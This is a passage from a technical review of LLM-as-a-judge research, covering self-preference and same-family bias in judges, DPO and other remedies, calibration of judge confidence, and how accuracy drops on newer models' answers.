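Disguising the answers with synonyms helped all four judges, but only by about three to seven points. Mistral's results count against the theory that judges prefer their own answers because they recognize them, since it rarely identified its own answers and still preferred its own wrong answer about 73% of the time. The synonyms also lowered recognition by only one to three points.

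A stronger disguise increased self-preference instead. In this test, the judge first paraphrased the competing answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. Mahbub and Feng attribute the increase to shared belief, meaning that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer whose content it agrees with, which is usually its own. A disguise cannot remove this cause without changing the content of the answer.

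Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the original news-summary experiments with their control. GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries 47% to 49% of the time but other models' worse summaries 67% to 70% of the time, which is the reverse of self-preference. The samples were small (59 and 104 summaries) and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so the result weakens the case for self-recognition but doesn't refute it.

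### Familiar text and related models

A judge might also favour text that it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges rate low-perplexity text higher than people do, even when another model wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this bias would lead a judge to favour its own text even if it did not recognise it.

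Familiarity could also explain why replacing two words with synonyms affects self-preference, because an unexpected word raises an answer's perplexity most for the model that wrote it.

But familiarity probably explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' errors on their own and other models' outputs at similar perplexity. On programming problems, judges wrongly favoured their own outputs 1.48 times as much as others', even among the most predictable outputs. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03, so familiarity may explain nearly all of the effect there. The ratio on programming problems rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

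If familiarity matters, judges should also favour related models, which learn from similar data. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four model families. No judge graded its own answers. Comparing how a judge treats its own family and other families would mix bias with quality, so the team kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, in percent:

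| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Other three judges, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 |

In all four cases, the judge from the same family as the model was more favourable to its answers than the other judges were, by 6.7 points on average. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges rated them much lower than the Yi judge did. The Yi judge looked neutral because it gave Yi's answers slightly less support than it gave the others'. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

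Text from their own family was much more predictable to these judges, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with 4 for other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the coefficient for shared family fell by 61%, but a smaller effect remained. They do not claim this proves that predictability causes the preference, because good answers may both be more predictable and deserve to be preferred.

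The average family effect is probably too low for judges that give stable verdicts, because the 55.4% of pairs in which the verdict changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties. Among the remaining pairs the effect was 21.1 points, but these are a selected group that gives more weight to the more stable judges.

### Whether preference tuning strengthens the effect

None of these studies compares the same judge before and after preference tuning alone. Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their finished chat versions, which also went through SFT. Each model judged its own answers against the other version's. The table gives the DBG scores, calculated from the published win rates:

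| Model | Pretrained version as judge | Chat version as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −12.8 | −11.2 |

They conclude that post-training does not make self-preference worse. The scores are inconclusive, because the chat version scored higher in three of the five cases. Uncertainty also distorts the comparison. The gold judges preferred the chat version's answers in every pairing, so random verdicts would raise the pretrained version's score and lower the chat version's.

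Another of their experiments separates SFT from full post-training, at least in part. Here, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B judged their own answers against each other's:

| Training | Llama's DBG score | Qwen's DBG score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| SFT on the same conversations | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Each developer's full post-training | 6.1 | 7.6 |

Both models favoured themselves more after full post-training than after SFT alone. Preference tuning could be the reason, since it gives each model a more distinctive style and makes that style more probable, but this is an inference. The training data could also explain the low scores in the middle row, because the SFT experiment used the same data for both models, while the developers used different data for each.

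Some self-preference in implicit rewards follows from their definition. The log-ratio averages to the KL divergence over the policy's own answers, which is never negative, and its average over the reference model's answers is never positive. A DPO model's implicit reward therefore scores its own answers at least as high, on average, as those of the model it started from. Some of this advantage is deserved if training improved the answers, but it would exist even if training had made them worse. The argument does not extend to answers from unrelated models.

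A judge may inherit self-preference from the chat model it started from, even though training on judgement pairs does not directly make the judge's own answers to users more probable.

### DPO and steering vectors as remedies

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DPO can remove self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three gold judges from other model families decided by majority which summary was better.

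For DPO, the preferred output was the gold judges' choice and the rejected output was the other choice. These are verdict-only judgement pairs, so the result is a DPO-trained judge. The alternative was a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that a program adds to the model's internal state as it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. The team built such vectors in two ways, by averaging differences between biased and unbiased cases (contrast) and by optimising the vector directly. They did each with authorship labels shown and hidden. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each method changed:

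| Method | Wrongly picked its own summary | Correctly picked GPT-3.5's | Correctly picked its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| Contrast vector, labels shown | 97 | 20 | 93 |
| Contrast vector, labels hidden | 97 | 23 | 87 |
| Optimised vector, labels shown | 23 | 83 | 78 |
| Optimised vector, labels hidden | 97 | 50 | 47 |

Higher figures are better in the first results column and worse in the other two. The contrast vectors changed nearly every verdict for the judge's own summary, whether or not the verdict was correct, so they mainly made the judge choose the other summary. DPO corrected fewer biased verdicts but was far more selective. A prompt that warned the judge about its bias corrected no biased verdicts.

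DPO's 49% may still be too optimistic. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on all examples of the three kinds and describe no separate test set, so they apparently tested the judge on verdicts it had seen in training. The correction could be weaker on new articles. The researchers also tried only one DPO configuration, with a small adapter added to the model and three passes through the data, so other configurations might work better.

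The labels are a more serious problem, because people sided with Llama on most of the supposedly biased verdicts. They agreed with the gold judges on only 43.8% of these, compared with 90.5% of the cases where Llama correctly picked GPT-3.5's summary and 84.7% of those where it correctly picked its own. Reversing all the supposedly biased verdicts would therefore have moved the judge further from human opinion. The experiment shows that DPO can shift verdicts towards a chosen set of labels with little effect elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that DPO removes an actual bias.

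### Changing the task or the judge

Disguising authorship takes little effort, but it can make a judge reject its own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included those cases, swapping in two synonyms as a disguise raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, and lowered it for three, by up to 2.8 points.

Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict has inconsistent results. Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison, in which the judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins the majority of these is chosen. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller.

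The simplest remedy is not to let a model judge its own answers. For the same reason, a model that grades its own training data needs particular care. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest excluding related models as well. This applies to trained judges too, since SFR-Judge-8B and SFR-Judge-70B both started from Llama models and might favour Llama's answers. None of these experiments tests whether training on judgement pairs removes a judge's preference for related models.

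A panel of judges from different model families dilutes any one judge's preference for its own family. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates. The winner differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of this difference comes from family preference, because judges also disagree for other reasons. A panel consisting only of Gemma differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, mainly because Gemma's verdicts so often depended on the order of the answers.

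Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network to adjust the ratings from ten judges, using features such as how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

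Some of that narrowing is automatic, because the network was trained to reduce disagreement. Better evidence comes from 100 new prompts with human labels, where the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method cannot correct a bias that most of the judges share. If most of them prefer long answers, the consensus will be biased toward long answers, and the adjustment may push a fairer judge the same way.

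## Miscalibrated confidence

A judge's mistakes do less harm if the judge is unsure when it makes them, because developers can then accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers. Most judges that researchers have tested are too confident for this to work, and DPO's math gives a reason to expect the same of judges trained with it.

### Measuring calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the verdicts. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

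| Verdicts in bin | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105. It would change somewhat with different bins.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless. This judge is right 73% of the time, so if it reported 73% for every verdict, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would not help anyone tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at separating the two, and 1 when it separates them perfectly. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would ruin the calibration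 but leave AUROC unchanged.

### Three sources of confidence

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure a judge's confidence in three ways. The first is to ask the judge for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. The second is to sample ten verdicts and take the share that agree with the majority. The third is to read the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1.

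When a judge writes a rationale first, the probability of its verdict token can differ widely from the agreement among its sampled verdicts. Suppose that seven of ten sampled rationales favour A and three favour B, for an agreement of 0.7. The judge has already reached a conclusion in each rationale, so the verdict token may have a probability close to 1 in all ten. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used JudgeBench to test seven judges that reason before giving a verdict. A score based on the highest token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64, and for four of the judges it was within 0.04 of chance (0.5).

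### Why DPO sharpens verdicts

The effect of DPO on confidence can be derived for the simplest case, a judge that writes only "A" or "B". Take a group of comparisons that the judge cannot tell apart, and let q be the share of them in which the label favours A. Let p be the probability of "A" under the policy and p_ref its probability under the reference model. The log-odds of p are logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The margin of "A" over "B" is then:

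m = β [logit p − logit p_ref]

"A" is the preferred output in a share q of the pairs and "B" in the rest, so the average loss is:

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = q. Solving for p gives:

logit p = logit p_ref + logit(q) / β

With q = 0.7, β = 0.1 and p_ref = 0.5, logit q is 0.847 and logit p is 8.47, which makes p about 0.9998. The judge will be right about 70% of these comparisons, with a token probability of 99.98%. The next table gives p for other values, again with p_ref = 0.5:

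| Label frequency q | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9998 |

A developer who has the reference model can undo the sharpening, at least in this ideal case, and recover a calibrated probability from the judge's miscalibrated raw token probability. Multiplying the change in log-odds from the reference model by β gives 0.1 × 8.47 = 0.847, and σ(0.847) is 0.7.

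Adding an SFT term reduces this overconfidence, because the SFT loss alone is lowest at p = q. With a weight of 0.2, the value used for RISE-Judge, the best p in the example falls from 0.9998 to about 0.78. Con-J's weight of one millionth would make no visible difference.

When a judge writes a long rationale before its verdict, DPO has less effect on the verdict token because it can also widen the margin by changing the rationale. The judge's verdicts can then become sharper through its choice of rationale. If the labels depend only on the verdict, the exact optimum raises the probability of every judgement ending in "A" by the same factor relative to those ending in "B". The total probability of "A" over all rationales again reaches 0.9998, so repeated samples would almost always agree. The effect is probably weaker in real training, which uses only a few rationales for each comparison.

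Most datasets also have only one label per comparison, so q is always 0 or 1 and the margin has no limit. A judge that memorised its training data would become certain of everything, whether it was trained with DPO or SFT. In practice, a model treats similar comparisons alike, so their conflicting labels average out and keep q between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning also pushes verdict probabilities toward 0 or 1. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a KL penalty of strength β, the same kind of calculation gives logit p = logit p_ref + (2q − 1) / β, which makes p 0.98 in the example. Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the more frequent label.

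### Calibration before and after DPO

The closest test of this prediction comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They argue, without the calculation above, that DPO fits the probabilities of preferences and leaves the probabilities of outputs uncalibrated. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. The seven tasks are not comparisons of two answers, but in three of them the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its own answer is correct, which is a form of grading. For these questions and for the classification tasks, each DPO pair contrasted the right label with a random wrong one, and β was 0.05. The table gives averages over all seven tasks:

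| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered the ECE only because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed close to 1. Xie and colleagues divided the model's answers on BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the untrained model was right 64.5% of the time and the DPO model 75.8%, both with an average confidence of 1.000. After SFT, the model was right 75.2% of the time with a confidence of 0.755.

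The results for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fit the derivation well. After DPO, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.000 for a group of answers that were right 27% of the time, and 1.000 for a group that were right 62% of the time. With a β this small, the derivation predicts a jump like this at around 50% accuracy. Before DPO, the jump came at too low an accuracy, and the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.977 for answers that were right only 34% of the time. However, Qwen3 had already been trained with reinforcement learning and was overconfident before DPO, so the experiment is better evidence that DPO preserves sharp confidence than that it creates it.

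The nearest evidence for judges that compare answers is from *VERA*, by Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to write single-token verdicts, then trained them further with DPO on Chatbot Arena comparisons (β = 0.1). On human judgements from MT-Bench, DPO changed the AUROC of the verdict token's probability from 0.732 to 0.734 for the smaller judge and from 0.734 to 0.728 for the larger one. Accuracy changed by less than half a point.

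AUROC cannot show whether DPO has sharpened a judge's confidence, because sharpening moves confidences apart without changing their order if the reference model is neutral. A judge whose confidence rose from 0.7 to 0.9998 could have the same AUROC as before. There appears to be no published measurement of calibration error for a dedicated judge before and after DPO, so sharpening remains a prediction for such judges.

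Developers might use chat models tuned with DPO as prompted judges, and these models tend to be overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notable overconfidence in the DPO versions of Tülu, OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B.

### Overconfidence in prompted judges

Tian and colleagues tested 14 general models as prompted judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

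| Judge | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The strongest reasoning models did better, with errors of about 0.12 for stated confidence.

These errors are probably too high. An accuracy of 26.9% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the team presumably measured consistent accuracy, which requires the judge to be right in both orders. The table would then compare that accuracy with the judge's confidence in a single verdict. GPT-4o would still be overconfident. Even if it got one of the two orders right in every pair it failed, it would be right 75% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged roughly 89%.

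Stated confidence is the least bad of the three sources in the table. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also found it better calibrated than token probabilities. The average calibration error was 0.12 when the prompt asked a judge for the probability that A was better, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

A judge's stated confidence can be better or worse calibrated than agreement among its repeated samples, depending on the model. On human preferences, Radharapu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.121 for Llama 70B's stated confidence and 0.223 for agreement among ten samples. For Qwen 32B, stated confidence had the higher error, at 0.194 compared with 0.065 for agreement. They also found that, on questions with objectively correct answers, J1's reinforcement learning was associated with a higher error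 in stated confidence for the 8B Llama judge (0.174 to 0.213) and a lower one for the 70B judge (0.131 to 0.074).

Some of the overconfidence is present before a model is trained to judge. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. The post-trained average rose to 0.22 when the prompt used the chat format, with separate user and assistant turns. These models had gone through each developer's full post-training, so the increase cannot be attributed to preference tuning alone.

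The team then showed each model a question and a proposed answer, placing the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 points when the team measured the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high".

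A judge that gives a verdict and then rates its confidence in it is in a similar position. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced the problem by presenting the model's answer as the user's. A developer could do the same by pasting a verdict into a new prompt and asking how likely it is to be right, but the experiment did not include judges that compare answers.

### Scores that track quality but pick badly

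A judge whose scores look reliable on average can still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all answers, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But choosing the top-rated answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

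The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation in scores is between prompts, which account for about 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge that recognises which prompts generally get weak answers will have a good overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

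Ties made the choice worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two similar candidates received the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg gives an example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, a random choice among them has an expected quality of 0.74, even though the judge may have rated the answers fairly as a group.

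Asking the same judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the information missing from its ratings. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Both figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Stronger evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs that the judge had rated as ties although the reference scores differed. In direct comparison, it gave a verdict on nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The gains were less reliable when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

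### Reading confidence from hidden states

A judge's internal state may contain better information about its errors than its output does. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes to extract this information. A probe takes the numbers in one of the model's middle layers at the last token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to estimate the chance that the verdict is right. Training minimises the Brier score, the average squared difference between this estimate and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). The judge does not change, and a probe needs about a tenth of the computation of drawing ten samples from the judge.

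The team trained the probes on PPE and tested them there and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. The table gives the ECE of the probe and of stated confidence:

| Judge | PPE Correctness, stated / probe | JudgeBench, stated / probe | RewardBench, stated / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.174 / 0.075 | 0.188 / 0.119 | 0.038 / 0.145 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.145 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.067 |
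| J1 Llama 8B | 0.213 / 0.069 | 0.263 / 0.135 | 0.007 / 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 / 0.018 | 0.155 / 0.074 | 0.078 / 0.140 |

On RewardBench, the probes were worse than stated confidence for all four judges. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are usually right on this easier benchmark, so their high stated confidence happens to be accurate, while the probes are too cautious. The probes' estimates still seem to reflect how often a judge fails on the hard comparisons used to train them.

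A probe can also have a low ECE on JudgeBench without reliably distinguishing correct verdicts from errors. For the prompted Llama 8B judge, the probe's AUROC there was 0.52, barely better than chance. It had mostly learned to assign modest confidence to every verdict. For the prompted Qwen 32B judge, the probe's AUROC was 0.71, which is useful but far from reliable.

Xu and colleagues use a simpler measure of the hidden state. For each possible verdict, they subtract the average hidden state for wrong judgements from the average for correct ones, then check how closely the hidden state for a new judgement aligns with that difference. On MT-Bench, before any training of the 8B judge, this measure had an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.636 for token probabilities. After DPO, token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.736 compared with 0.727. Hidden states may therefore add little to ranking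 verdicts by reliability when a trained judge writes only a verdict.

Both methods need labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals, so developers can't apply them to judges they can use only through a company's interface. Retraining the judge can change its internal states, so the probe may need retraining too.

### Recalibrating with labelled examples

Recalibration leaves the judge alone and converts its confidence s into a better one with a formula fitted to labelled examples. The two common formulas are:

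temperature scaling: σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a × logit(s) + b)

If the reference model is neutral, temperature scaling with T = 1/β exactly corrects the sharpened judge in the derivation. With T = 10, its confidence of 0.9998 becomes 0.7. But temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across 0.5. If a judge is 90% sure of verdicts that are right only 40% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the 90% only to just above 50%. Platt scaling can lower it below 50% because it includes the offset b.

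*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in its text ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.475 on a dataset about emotional arousal. After fitting on 1,000 labelled texts from the same dataset, the ECE fell to 0.176 with temperature scaling and 0.025 with Platt scaling. The Brier score after Platt scaling was still 0.227, only a little better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give. The corrected confidence was therefore well calibrated but carried little information about which ratings were right.

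A formula for correcting a judge's confidence may not work outside the domain it was fitted in. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 prompted judges that stated the probability that an answer was correct, across eight domains including mathematics, programming and summarisation. Platt scaling fitted in one domain and applied to another had a harm rate of 0.34, presumably the share of transfers in which it made the probabilities worse. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new domain had a harm rate of 0.09.

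Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing a judge's accuracy in the two domains is not enough to detect a bad transfer. Suppose a recalibrated judge reports confidences of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, and the verdicts at each level are right that often in the original domain. In a new domain, the low-confidence verdicts might be right 75% of the time and the high-confidence ones 25%. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.5. In their experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the calibration error after transfer was 0.25 with one set of answers and 0.09 with another.

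Each domain had only 40 items, and most of the judges were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Following the practical advice still takes little time, since it means labelling 16 examples.

Developers can also correct confidence through training. Xie and colleagues used a model's confidence to decide which TriviaQA questions needed a document search, and the better calibration after SFT gave them more control over how many questions were searched. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions sent to search only from 25% to 31%, because few confidences lay between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A developer who sends a judge's uncertain verdicts to people needs similar control over how many they review. An earlier method, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), adds a calibration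 term to DPO itself and lowered the ECE of a Mistral-7B chat model on six datasets.

Combining judges helps in some cases. Tian and colleagues gave one model the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges and asked it for a final verdict. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 77.4% when judging alone to 86.3% in this role, and its ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. GPT-4o was no more accurate, and its ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.44.

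### Conformal intervals

Conformal methods put a range around an estimate, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the true value. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) applied them to Elo ratings, which rank chat models by their wins and losses against each other. They compared ratings based on prompted judges with ratings based on human votes for 55 models. For each model, they divided the error of the judge-based rating by that rating's estimated sampling error. They then used the value that covers 90% of these ratios, with a small correction for sample size, to set the width of the range for a new model.

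The guarantee requires the new model to be exchangeable with the 55, in effect drawn from the same population, and it holds only on average over models. With ordinary win, tie and loss verdicts, every judge rated weak models too low and strong models too high. An interval that is right 90% of the time overall could therefore fail more often for the strongest models, which are often the ones of interest.

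The intervals were also wide, with medians from 132 to 261 Elo points depending on the judge. A lead of 132 points corresponds to winning 68% of comparisons, so intervals this wide would hide many real differences between models. Kargi and Salinas attribute the width to the verdicts, which count a narrow win and a clear win the same. When they converted the gap between the judge's scores into a calibrated probability of winning, the average error fell from between 27.5 and 63.4 points with verdicts alone to 17.9, and the intervals became much narrower. Other researchers have used conformal methods to put ranges around single scores or to let a judge abstain from unreliable comparisons.

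### Bias as miscalibration on a group

A judge can be well calibrated overall and biased within groups of comparisons. Suppose that it is 80% confident in answer A in all of the following cases:

| Comparisons | Judge's confidence in A | How often people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| A is longer (half) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| A is shorter (half) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as the largest gap between a judge's confidence and human preference in any confidence range within a group. Groups can depend on position, length, or whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. Under this definition, a judge can have an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and still be biased, for example if it overrates longer answers by 15 points and underrates shorter ones by the same amount.

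The method, CaLLM, adjusts the judge's confidence after the fact so that it is approximately calibrated on many groups at once, which is known as multicalibration. It uses the original confidence and an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so nobody has to name every bias in advance. The paper proves a limit on the bias for any group where the embedding captures the pattern of the judge's errors. For known groups supplied directly, such as "A is longer", the limit holds without that condition. Some corrections move the confidence across 0.5 and so change the verdict. On five datasets, CaLLM reduced miscalibration on both named and unnamed groups and made the judges more accurate.

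The limit is weaker for rare groups, and a bias can remain at full size if the embedding captures neither the group nor the errors. The definition also treats human preference as the standard of correctness, so a judge that favours long answers as much as people do counts as unbiased. It doesn't require a judge to give the same verdict when two answers swap places. CaLLM learns its corrections from labelled comparisons and, like other forms of recalibration, may need new labels when the task changes.

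## Loss of accuracy on newer answers and unseen questions

A trained judge learns from answers by the models available when its developers collected the data. Newer models soon replace those, and users ask new questions, so the judge grades text unlike its training data. Earlier sections described how implicit rewards and recalibration formulas also do worse on unfamiliar data, while the evidence in this section concerns DPO-trained judges directly.

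Newer answers can also be harder for any judge to grade. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that most models recognise correct solutions reliably, but are more likely to accept a wrong solution if a strong model wrote it. Weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model may overlook something early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. In the train example, a judge can check in one line that 3 hours minus 35 minutes is not 2 hours 35 minutes. If the train had crossed into another time zone, a strong model might miss that but still get all its arithmetic right.

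### The shelf-life experiment

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used strong models as a stand-in for future ones. Nine models each wrote 20 solutions to each of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The four weak models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts, and the five strong ones in 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer, but Ministral-8B, a weak model, came out a month after two of them.

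The team built one training set from weak models' answers and another from strong models' answers to the same problems, with about 70,000 examples in each. GPT-4o wrote the judgements, and the team sorted them by verdict. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B each in three ways, with SFT alone, with DPO alone (β = 0.1) and with both losses weighted equally, which gave nine judges per training set. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model.

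Let A(t, e) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on t answers and tested on e answers, using problems that were not in the training data. The last column applies each measure to the Llama judge trained with both losses:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | 55.3 − 58.5 = −3.2 |
| Refresh advantage | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | 59.3 − 55.3 = 4.0 |
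| Backward compatibility | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | 57.6 − 58.5 = −0.9 |
| Compatibility shift | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | 57.6 − 59.3 = −1.7 |

Future-proofing is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it evaluates newer answers instead of older ones. The refresh advantage is the accuracy gained on newer answers by retraining on them. Backward compatibility is the difference in accuracy between the new judge and the old one on older answers. The compatibility shift is the difference between the new judge's accuracy on older answers and its accuracy on newer ones.

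### Results on newer and older answers

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers:

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
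| | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a single score has a sampling error of about one point and the smallest differences may be chance.

The drops in the first results column measure more than ageing. Even the untrained models, used as prompted judges, lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on strong answers, and four of the nine trained judges lost less than the model they started from. The refresh advantage is a better measure because it compares two judges on the same test. It was 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO. After retraining with DPO, all three judges were more accurate on strong answers than their predecessors had been on weak ones.

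Judges trained on weak answers with both the SFT and DPO losses scored 53% to 65% on strong answers, while SFT judges trained on strong answers scored only 42% to 48%. The training method therefore mattered more than the age of the data, and the small refresh advantage for SFT does not make it the safer choice. DPO alone was less dependable than the combined losses. Even after retraining, the Llama judge trained with DPO scored only 40.9% on strong answers, slightly less than with SFT.

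Retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy on older answers, and three of the nine improved. Developers can therefore usually replace an old judge with a retrained one, though scores from the two are not strictly comparable.

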